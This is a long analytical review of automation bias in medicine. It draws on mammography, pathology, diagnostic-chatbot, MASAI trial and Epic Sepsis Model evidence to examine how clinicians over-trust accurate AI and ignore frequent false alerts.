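Here a is the AI's accuracy, A1 is the clinicians' accuracy when the AI is right, and A0 is their accuracy when it is wrong. In the main part of the experiment the AI was right 70% of the time, so for the inexperienced radiologists:

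0.70 × 79.7% + 0.30 × 19.8% = 61.7%

If the AI were wrong only 2% of the time, the same readers would reach:

0.98 × 79.7% + 0.02 × 19.8% = 78.5%

| Radiologists | AI right (A1) | AI wrong (A0) | Team accuracy, 30% of suggestions wrong | Team accuracy, 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 61.7% | 78.5% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64.4% | 80.2% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71.3% | 81.6% |

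Someone who copied every suggestion in the main part of the experiment would have scored 70%. Only the very experienced group scored higher, and only slightly. The other two groups followed most of the wrong suggestions and did not follow about a fifth of the right ones.

Readers would probably rely more on a nearly perfect system than on one that was wrong 30% of the time, but the last column assumes they would rely on both equally. People who seldom see a mistake have less reason to look for one, and Lyell and colleagues note that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias. With more reliance, A0 would be lower than the experiment suggests.

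Team accuracy would barely change if the inexperienced readers stopped catching wrong suggestions altogether, so that A0 fell to zero. At a 2% error rate, it would drop from 78.5% to 78.1%. But 10,000 mammograms would include 200 wrong suggestions, and the readers would correct none of them instead of about 40. Greater trust might also lead readers to accept more of the right suggestions, which would raise A1. Overall accuracy could therefore improve even though the readers no longer caught any wrong suggestions, and a hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would not notice the loss of this safeguard.

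The formula also shows how good an AI must be before it helps. If clinicians working alone have accuracy U, the AI improves on that only when

a > (U − A0) ÷ (A1 − A0)

Dratsch and colleagues did not measure how well the radiologists performed without AI suggestions. If the inexperienced group would have scored 70% alone, the AI would have to be right in at least 84% of cases to improve their accuracy.

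The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists at every level, but poor evidence of how often this happens in real clinics. Sánchez observes that the error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use and that no patient's care depended on the readings. A real system's mistakes may also be easier or harder to spot than those the researchers planted.

### Physicians trained to question a chatbot

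The radiologists had to look at a suggestion for every mammogram, but Qazi and colleagues (2026) let physicians choose whether to consult the AI. Their trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, included 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

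Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each answer came from. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the scoring gave credit for plausible diagnoses, findings that supported or opposed them, the final choice of diagnosis, and sensible next steps.

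The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the groups scored 90.5% and 76.1%, respectively.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the flawed group contained no planted error. If physicians did equally well on those cases in both groups, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points would correspond to about 23 points on the cases with errors. In addition, only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

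The training course did not prevent the harm, but it may have reduced it. Sánchez notes that nobody can tell without an untrained group, and everyone in the trial had taken the course. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an additional safeguard on 72 AI-trained physicians.

There was also no group without AI advice, so part of the 14-point gap may be help that the flawed group did not receive rather than harm from the errors. Dratsch's experiment has the same limitation. Lyell and colleagues did test the students without support, so the rise in withheld medicines from 7.4% to 64.3% is a direct estimate of harm from false warnings, at least among students.

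### How far experience protects

The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's report *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. When the AI suggested the wrong category, they gave the right one more than twice as often as inexperienced colleagues, but their accuracy was still 37 percentage points lower than when the suggestion was correct.

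The difference between the groups seems to come partly from how people judged their own skill. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that the inexperienced radiologists gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill at assigning categories a two. Deferring to the AI is reasonable for someone who holds those beliefs, but the beliefs were mistaken. The experiment had encouraged the belief in the AI's accuracy by starting with ten correct suggestions.

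Other studies suggest that experienced readers can resist wrong advice completely. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who interpreted 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as an aneurysm (a bulge in the artery wall). Inexperienced readers called those scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

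*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a similar split among radiologists in training. Misleading estimates nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on cancers. Advanced residents, who had completed a period of training in breast imaging, did about as well with misleading estimates as with accurate ones. Early-stage residents chose the right BI-RADS category for only 44% of cancers even when the AI was right, so trust in the AI does not fully explain their errors.

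These two studies were small, and dividing nine readers by experience leaves very few in each group. The tasks may also explain why wrong suggestions misled very experienced readers on mammograms but not on aneurysms. An expert may be able to tell from a marked artery's shape whether it has an aneurysm, whereas neighbouring BI-RADS categories can be hard to tell apart. When the image is ambiguous, even an expert has less evidence for rejecting a wrong suggestion.

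The pathology experiment suggests that experience helps modestly. Rosbach and colleagues grouped participants into four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15, and scored their reliance on the AI from 0 to 1. Reliance was 0.06 lower for each step up in experience. It was also slightly lower among participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates. But participants who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a clinician's confidence is a poor sign that they have checked the AI's advice.

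Familiarity with the software may work against clinical experience. PSQH, drawing on Goddard's review, describes evidence that clinicians who get used to a technology can come to doubt their own instincts and accept inaccurate information from it. The radiologists in Dratsch's study first used their supposed AI on the day of the experiment. None of these experiments included people with long experience of both clinical work and the software, such as a radiologist with 20 years of practice and five years of daily use of one product.

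### The same advice from a person

The term "automation bias" implies that people would treat the same advice differently if it came from a human. Gaube and colleagues tested this with 265 physicians in the United States and Canada. Of these, 138 were radiologists and 127 worked in internal or emergency medicine, where doctors often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them.

Each physician saw eight chest X-rays, each with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Some physicians were told that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

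Wrong advice made both groups of physicians much less accurate, and labeling the advice as coming from AI made no significant difference. Radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but their diagnoses were no less affected by it. Surveys of staff trust in AI could therefore mislead a hospital about how much its staff rely on it.

In the two cases with bad advice, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians were wrong both times. Gaube and colleagues call these people "susceptible" and found that none of the personal characteristics they measured predicted who would be. Two cases are very few for sorting people into types, since a physician with a 50% chance of error on each case would be wrong on both a quarter of the time, even if the advice had no effect.

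The result weakens the idea that people defer especially to machines, but does not rule it out. For the internal and emergency physicians, the effect of the label on accuracy had a p-value of 0.08, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Rosbach and colleagues favour the view that people do treat algorithms differently, and suggest that people see them as competent and objective. Their experts moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, whereas people usually move about 30% of the way towards outside advice. That comparison is weak because the tasks and the advisers' accuracy differed.

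Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also asked, in a reply to Qazi's trial, whether the result shows a bias towards machines at all. The trial cannot settle this, because both groups had ChatGPT's recommendations and no group received the same planted errors from a colleague. If physicians would have believed a consultant's mistaken note just as readily, the problem is how they treat advice in general.

Alberdi et al. argue that many of these errors come from ordinary reasoning under uncertainty rather than from any special attitude to machines, and that the outcome depends on the case, the person's skill and the design of the software. Gaube's results fit this well. Bad advice did the most damage on X-rays where the abnormality lay in a place readers often overlook, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs.

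Even if clinicians treat advice from software and colleagues alike, software gives them far more of it. A colleague comments on the occasional difficult case, usually when asked, and the two clinicians can discuss how sure they are. Software can produce advice on every case before a clinician has looked at it, and a flaw in the software can produce the same wrong suggestion in every hospital that uses it.

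## Missing what a usually reliable system misses

When software fails to flag a problem, the clinician may make an error of omission because, unlike with wrong advice, nothing appears on the screen to question. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students prescribed dangerous medicines more often when the software failed to warn them than when they had no software.

When a system seldom fails, clinicians are more likely to miss its failures, because they get little practice at spotting them and have little reason to keep looking. Psychologists had described three mechanisms behind this before AI reached the clinic. Detection can fall as a monitoring session goes on (the vigilance decrement), people can check a reliable system too little (complacency), and they can miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). A hospital needs to know which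 of these it faces, because rest breaks, for example, might fix a vigilance decrement but would not change how rare cancers are.

Most of the clinical evidence comes from breast screening, where readers examine thousands of similar images and cancer registries later reveal many of the cancers they missed.

### Time on task

During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after the first 30 to 45 minutes of a shift. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes how the psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in experiments. Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand for two hours and tried to spot when it jumped two positions instead of one. They caught fewer double jumps after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended limiting such shifts to 30 minutes. Similar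 thinking later shaped the rules for breaks in other screening work, which come every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening and every 20 to 30 minutes in airport baggage screening.

Reading mammograms looks like the same kind of work. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the protocol for an English trial, calls it "repetitive and frequently intellectually unchallenging". The researchers randomly assigned batches of mammograms to be read by both readers in the same order, as usual, or in opposite orders, so that each reader would be at their best for different women's images. Reversing the order did not increase the number of cancers found.

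Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then used the trial's data, which covered 1,069,566 women and 360 readers, to look directly for a vigilance decrement. Readers' cancer detection rate did not change as they worked through up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of women they recalled for tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, so they raised fewer false alarms, and their average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55.

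In an earlier Norwegian study of 610,104 women, cancer detection did fall slightly over the first 100 cases of a session, by 0.2 per 1,000 women, while false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries became more reluctant to recall women as the session went on, and that this led to more missed cancers in Norway because readers there were already recalling women more selectively.

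Mackworth's double jump lasted only a moment, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it, and readers choose their own pace and breaks. These conditions probably explain much of the difference. A classic vigilance decrement is therefore a weak explanation for cancers that radiologists miss when they use AI. It is more plausible for brief signals, such as a polyp that stays in view for a few seconds of live colonoscopy video, but the English data don't cover such tasks.

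### Constant reliability and complacency

Complacency depends on the system's record and on what else the person has to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) demonstrated complacency in a flight simulation. Volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to step in when it missed one. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the volunteers whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures.

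The researchers also had people do only the monitoring. These people caught failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people with other tasks missed them because they had moved their attention to tasks that seemed to need it more. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found the same pattern in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

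People can sensibly pay less attention to something that rarely goes wrong, but someone who never sees it fail has trouble judging how much less. The volunteers whose automation kept switching got regular reminders that it could fail. Airport security creates such reminders by adding images of fake weapons to scans of real luggage.

A radiologist using a good AI product is in the constant-reliability condition, and also has reports to write and colleagues to answer. A system's past record can also stop reflecting its current performance. In an editorial that Hall (2026) quotes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the radiologist Paola Clauser warned that even experienced colleagues who are used to a system performing well might overlook a change in its performance after an update to the software or the mammography machine.

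### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they are alert and working without automation. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a model in which rarity leads image readers to stop searching each image sooner and to require stronger evidence before calling anything suspicious. Their basic ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue need not change.

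Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgements, measures that ability separately from the reader's willingness to recall:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

c = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(1 − specificity)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A higher d′ means the reader separates diseased from healthy cases better. A higher c means the reader needs more evidence before recalling anyone, which lowers false alarms and raises misses.

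Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, compared how radiologists judged the same 758 mammograms in different circumstances. Half came from women who received a breast cancer diagnosis within two years. The original radiologists had read them during routine screening, where cancers are rare. For the study, three other radiologists read them in a set that was half cancers, first without AI and six weeks later with it. Both times they used the full Swedish procedure of double reading followed by a discussion of doubtful cases. Applying the two formulas to the published counts gives the last two columns here:

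| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 61% | 98% | 2.4 | 0.93 |
| Study, without AI | 81% | 67% | 1.3 | −0.22 |
| Study, with AI | 75% | 86% | 1.8 | 0.20 |

The radiologists in the study found many cancers that their predecessors had missed, but they also recalled a third of the healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was in the set and unconsciously lowered their threshold. That would explain the fall in c but not the fall in d′, which probably has other causes, since the study radiologists could not see earlier mammograms, biopsy history or reported symptoms.

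With AI, the radiologists became more cautious again about recalling women. Their thresholds moved towards the AI's, which matched the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening. By the measure d′ they became better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, and they recalled 71 fewer healthy women. But they also found fewer cancers, detecting 16 that they had missed without AI and missing 39 that they had detected without it. Most of the reversals involved abnormalities that the reader had rated only mildly suspicious. The more signs of cancer a mammogram showed, the less often a reader decided against recall because the AI disagreed.

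Al-Bazzaz and colleagues call this movement towards the AI's threshold a type of automation bias, distinct from a general increase in mistakes through over-reliance. They argue that a hospital could benefit from it by choosing the AI's threshold carefully. However, half the mammograms in their study showed cancer, so the balance of losses and gains could be quite different in an ordinary screening programme.

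AI also divides examinations into groups with different cancer rates. Suppose that 6 women in 1,000 have a visible cancer and that the software flags 100 of the 1,000 examinations, including 90% of those with cancer. The flagged group has 54 cancers per 1,000 examinations. The remaining 900 examinations contain 0.6 cancers, or about 0.7 per 1,000, which is one-ninth of the overall rate. A reader who can see the software's result knows which group an examination belongs to before looking at the images.

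### Early computer-aided detection

Radiologists met an older version of this problem in the 1990s and 2000s, when hospitals began to use computer-aided detection, software that marked mammograms using earlier pattern-recognition methods. It produced many false marks. Pesapane recalls in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that American hospitals adopted it widely and insurers paid for it, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the benefit everyone had assumed.

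Alberdi and colleagues reported in 2004 that readers who had the software's output found fewer of the cancers it failed to mark than readers who worked without it. Povyakalo and colleagues found in 2013 that the software slightly helped weaker readers with easier cancers and made the best readers worse at difficult ones. An average over all readers and all cancers would have hidden both effects.

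Laboratory experiments on rare targets produced similarly mixed results. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, accurate computer marks reduce the prevalence effect, while inaccurate ones increase the number of missed cancers. We can't infer from these results how often today's software misleads people, because it makes far fewer mistakes than the old products did, but they show that concern about unmarked cancers predates deep learning.

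### Cancers that current software misses

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested the effect with current commercial software. Ten readers from England's NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with AI, which marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers had chosen a set with many AI errors. It contained 26 cancers that the AI had marked correctly, 14 that it had missed, 14 healthy cases with false marks and six healthy cases that it had correctly left unmarked.

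On the 14 cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. A typical reader therefore found about ten of these cancers without AI and five or six with it.

False marks did no comparable damage. On healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, readers gave the right answer more often with AI (39%) than without it (21%). AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers would have recalled without AI. The AI put three marks on it, with scores of 10 to 35. With the marks, only two readers would have recalled the woman, and the low scores may have reassured the readers.

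In both groups of AI mistakes, readers recalled fewer women when they had AI. A general reluctance to recall could explain this, as it could in the Swedish study, which also used software from Lunit. Readers might have seen a suspicious patch, noticed that the AI had not marked it, and decided not to recall the woman.

Taib and colleagues favour a different explanation, that readers searched less. On cancers the AI missed, readers' eyes paused 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it. On healthy cases the AI falsely marked, each pause lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it. These differences of about 6% and 4% seem too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections, but they may reflect a larger change in what the readers were doing.

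Hall reports that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. But a reader looking at an unmarked mammogram cannot know whether the AI has missed a cancer or correctly found nothing, so a reader who relaxes should do so in both situations. The study probably had too few correctly unmarked cases, only six, to show this.

The experiment has other weaknesses. No group read the images a second time without AI, so some of the change could come from rereading them. The readers had little experience with the software. In a set with so many cancers, readers working alone were probably more willing to recall patients than they would be at work, which would inflate the 71%. Sánchez considers the result a signal that needs confirmation.

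### Where readers look

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, also tracked readers' eyes but did not choose cases so that the AI would often be wrong. Twelve radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without AI. The AI gave each examination a risk category, and the radiologist could click a button to see the AI's marks on the images.

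Overall accuracy improved. The area under the curve, which measures how well readers rank cancers above healthy cases and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, but this gain was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Reading time hardly changed.

With AI, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and they looked at the region containing the cancer for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. Coverage counts only the areas close to where the eyes rest. Experienced readers also take in a good deal from the rest of the image at a glance, so they may still have seen areas outside that coverage.

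In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers explains that a low score probably reassured readers and helped them move quickly through normal cases, while a high score prompted a second look. Her team calls this a more efficient search. It is more efficient when the AI is right, because the tissue that gets less attention is healthy. But the same shift in attention would make it harder to find a cancer in an area the AI did not mark. Gommers's results don't conflict with Taib's, because her accuracy figures average over all the cancers, most of which the AI could detect, while Taib's headline figure covers only cancers that the AI could not.

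Both sets also contained far more cancers than a screening list does. The visual search researcher Jeremy Wolfe raised this in an editorial that Hall (2025) describes in *Mammography Study*. Cancer prevalence in North American screening is about 0.4%, and using AI triage to remove half the exams would raise it to only 0.8% in the rest. Wolfe asked whether readers would nonetheless behave as if cancer had become much more common.

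Readers' suspicion of AI can also help patients. In another enriched experiment, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, AI gave the first opinion as a separate reader. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI rather than a person.

### One reader's year

NHS readers must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. To estimate how much the drop in Taib's experiment would matter in practice, we can assume that 6 in every 1,000 women have a cancer visible on the mammogram and that the AI marks 90% of those cancers.

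The reader's cases then include 30 cancers a year, of which the AI marks 27 and misses three. Working alone, the reader would find 71% of those three, or 2.1. With AI on the screen, the reader would find 39%, or 1.2, and so would miss about one more cancer a year.

Experience would also give the readers in this example little help, because they would face an AI-missed cancer only about once every four months. If the AI left nine-tenths of examinations unmarked, there would be 1,500 unmarked examinations for each of its three misses. A reader who spent 36 seconds on each examination, the median time in the English data, would take 15 hours to read those 1,500.

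The 90% figure may be too high. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined the scores that the AI product Transpara gave to Norwegian mammograms. An older version gave its highest score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds. Many of the interval cancers may not have been visible on the mammograms. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked back at the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 31%. The AI's sensitivity for visible cancers could therefore be somewhat under 90%. If it were 80%, the reader would meet six cancers a year that the AI had missed, and would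 miss about two more of them than before.

Against this loss we have to set any gain on the cancers that the AI does mark:

change in sensitivity = s × gain − (1 − s) × loss

Here s is the AI's sensitivity, "gain" is the rise in the reader's sensitivity on marked cancers, and "loss" is the fall on unmarked ones. With s at 90% and a loss of 32 percentage points, the reader needs a gain of 3.6 points, or one more cancer out of 27, to find as many cancers as without the AI. With s at 80%, the necessary gain is 8 points. A good AI can therefore make readers considerably worse at finding the cancers it misses and still increase the total number they find.

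### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial compared AI-supported reading with ordinary double reading, using version 1.7 of Transpara, the older version in the Norwegian study. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) covers two years of follow-up, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts of interval cancers.

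| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower, but chance could explain that difference, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The interval excludes the 20% increase that the trial's designers had set as the limit of acceptable harm.

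The gain in sensitivity may partly reflect overdiagnosis. The women were randomly assigned, so both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Yet after two years doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the comparison group. Without AI, most of the 65 additional cancers would presumably have stayed undetected until the next screening or later. Finding them early may help some women, but others may have had a cancer that would never have troubled them. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The interval-cancer result avoids this difficulty because it counts only cancers that screening did not catch and that later came to light.

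Hernström and colleagues tried to exploit the prevalence effect in the trial by showing readers each examination's risk score from the start. They intended this to create a "beneficial bias", with readers raising fewer false alarms when they knew cancer was very unlikely and missing fewer cancers when they knew it was fairly likely. The marks stayed hidden until the reader had finished the initial search, so they could not narrow it, though a low score still could.

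Readers still used their own judgment. They were told to recall every woman in the highest-scoring 1% or so unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they recalled only 38.9% of those women. Their use of the software may have changed with practice, since detection was 20% higher than in the comparison group among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that readers learned to work with the AI and came to trust it more as follow-up tests confirmed cancer in women it had flagged. Readers could learn little from those tests about the cancers the AI had missed, because a woman whom nobody recalls has no follow-up test.

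MASAI's favourable totals could include a harmful effect as large as Taib's. On the assumptions used for the single reader, the AI would have missed about 32 visible cancers among the 53,043 women in its group. A drop of 32 percentage points in radiologists' detection of those cancers would mean about ten more missed, which is small beside the 76 additional cancers that radiologists found in that group at screening. The loss could be larger than ten, because most low-scoring examinations had only one reader, while every examination in the comparison group had two.

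The published results do not show whether readers without AI found more of the cancers that the AI would have missed, because the researchers did not run the AI on the comparison group's mammograms. Running it on them afterwards would give a much better estimate than one based on Taib's 14 cancers.

Radiologists may miss more lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, when they use AI support. They found 31 invasive lobular cancers with AI and 40 without it, although they found more of the other main types with AI. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite a retrospective study that did not find lower AI scores for lobular cancers. But in a smaller Spanish study, radiologists also found fewer lobular cancers with AI. If the pattern is real, AI support harms some women with lobular cancer while helping women with other types.

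MASAI's result also depends on its setting. The trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine, in a country with unusually few recalls, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' screening experience. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports higher detection with AI elsewhere too, though not from randomised trials. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations after AI was introduced, and in a German study of 463,094 women it was 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without.

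Sánchez points out that researchers usually make trials large enough to detect a benefit but seldom large enough to detect a harm, so a lack of strong evidence of harm only weakly suggests safety. Data on larger numbers of women will come from Sweden, where many regions have begun to use AI-supported screening (Lund University, *AI support in breast cancer screening*), and from England, where a trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). At the rates assumed here, an AI would miss about 420 visible cancers in that many examinations.

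## Ignoring warnings when most are false

Most hospital alarms are false, and clinicians who have learned this may ignore the true ones as well. The usual explanation for this under-reliance is alert fatigue, a weaker response to warnings after exposure to many false or unimportant ones. Breast-screening software tends to cause the opposite problem, over-reliance, because it is right so often that the people reading the scans have little reason to doubt it.

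The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review, an independent validation found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Specificity was 83%, and about 7% of admissions involved sepsis. For 1,000 admissions, those rates give these counts:

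| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| Not flagged | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Of the patients it flagged, 13% had sepsis, compared with 6% of those it didn't flag and 7% of all patients, so neither a flag nor its absence gave clinicians much reason to change their minds.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside evaluations at different hospitals in which the model's area under the curve ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Some of the apparent accuracy came from clinicians' own judgment, because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases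 overall, but in 63% before clinicians suspected sepsis and in 53% before anyone ordered a blood culture.

### Why a clinician might reasonably stop responding

Suppose that a clinician can't tell true flags from false ones without checking. Checking is then worthwhile only if

positive predictive value × benefit of acting on a true flag > cost of checking a flag

If each check takes ten minutes, the 181 flags take about 30 hours, or 79 minutes for each septic patient flagged. That could be worthwhile, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. But a true flag helps only if it leads to earlier treatment. If doctors already suspected sepsis in half of the flagged septic patients, finding each new case would take more than two and a half hours of checking, leaving less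 time for other patients who may also be seriously ill.

As a compromise, a doctor can finish with the current patient before looking at a flag. This loses nothing for the seven in eight flags that are false, but when a flag is true, the delay shortens the early warning that the hospital bought the model to provide.

People may also respond to only some alerts. Psychologists call the tendency to act on a signal about as often as it is correct "probability matching". With the Epic figures, someone who matched perfectly and chose at random would check 23 of the 181 flags and find three of the 23 septic patients. Staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, according to the same commentary, which attributes this to workflow burden and alert fatigue as much as to the model. That rate matches the model's predictive value, but this may be a coincidence. Staff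 may also have chosen better than at random, and a doctor can act on an alert without clicking to acknowledge it.

Deciding to stop responding to alerts may be sensible at first, but it is hard to reverse, because a clinician who closes every alert unread won't notice if an update makes the alerts more accurate.

Clinicians who ignore alerts don't necessarily feel worn down by them. One interviewee in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said of the alerts in the hospital's record system, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". A hospital that asks staff whether alerts tire them could therefore get reassuring answers from people who have stopped reading the alerts.

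The same problem affects alarms that involve no prediction. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found 48 studies of alerts from devices worn by patients on ordinary wards. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive effects and four mixed effects. Nurses ignored alarms, including some that could have indicated real deterioration, and in some hospitals switched them off.

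### Overload and repetition

A clinician who weighs the value of alerts should keep responding to an accurate one, however often it appears. With desensitization, the response fades through repetition even if the alert remains just as accurate. Removing useless alerts would help in the first case, while changing an alert's appearance might help in the second.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for alert fatigue using the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The researchers called the first explanation "cognitive overload", meaning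 that clinicians receive more information than they have the time or attention to sort.

The results were consistent with overload. Clinicians who received more than the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 15.8% of them, while those who received fewer accepted 26.7%. After adjustment for other differences, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood of acceptance. About a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders had already appeared for the same patient in the same year, and each increase of five percentage points in that share was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of acceptance. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to acceptance.

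Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders month by month to look for desensitization. Only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, showed an early peak followed by a fall. Many of these patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitization. These clinicians already received thousands of alerts a year, so they may have become used to alerts in general before the new ones arrived. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

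The evidence for overload also has a weakness, because it comes from comparing different clinicians. Those who received more reminders tended to have sicker patients, and a doctor dealing with four illnesses in one visit may have good reason to postpone a vaccination. The effect of repeated reminders could also partly reflect consistency. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode later copies 87.9% of the time, as we would expect if they saw no reason to change their decision.

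### Override rates for medication alerts

The override rate is the share of alerts that clinicians reject. An older review that Ancker and colleagues cite put it at 49% to 96% for drug safety alerts. In their own data, it was over 99%.

In Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment, by contrast, almost two-thirds of the medical students obeyed a false warning and left out a medicine the patient needed. Students in a simulation see few alerts and have no history with the system. The clinicians in New York received a median of almost 1,000 drug alerts a year, nearly a third of them repeats for the same patient. The same type of software can therefore lead new users to trust it too much and experienced users to trust it too little.

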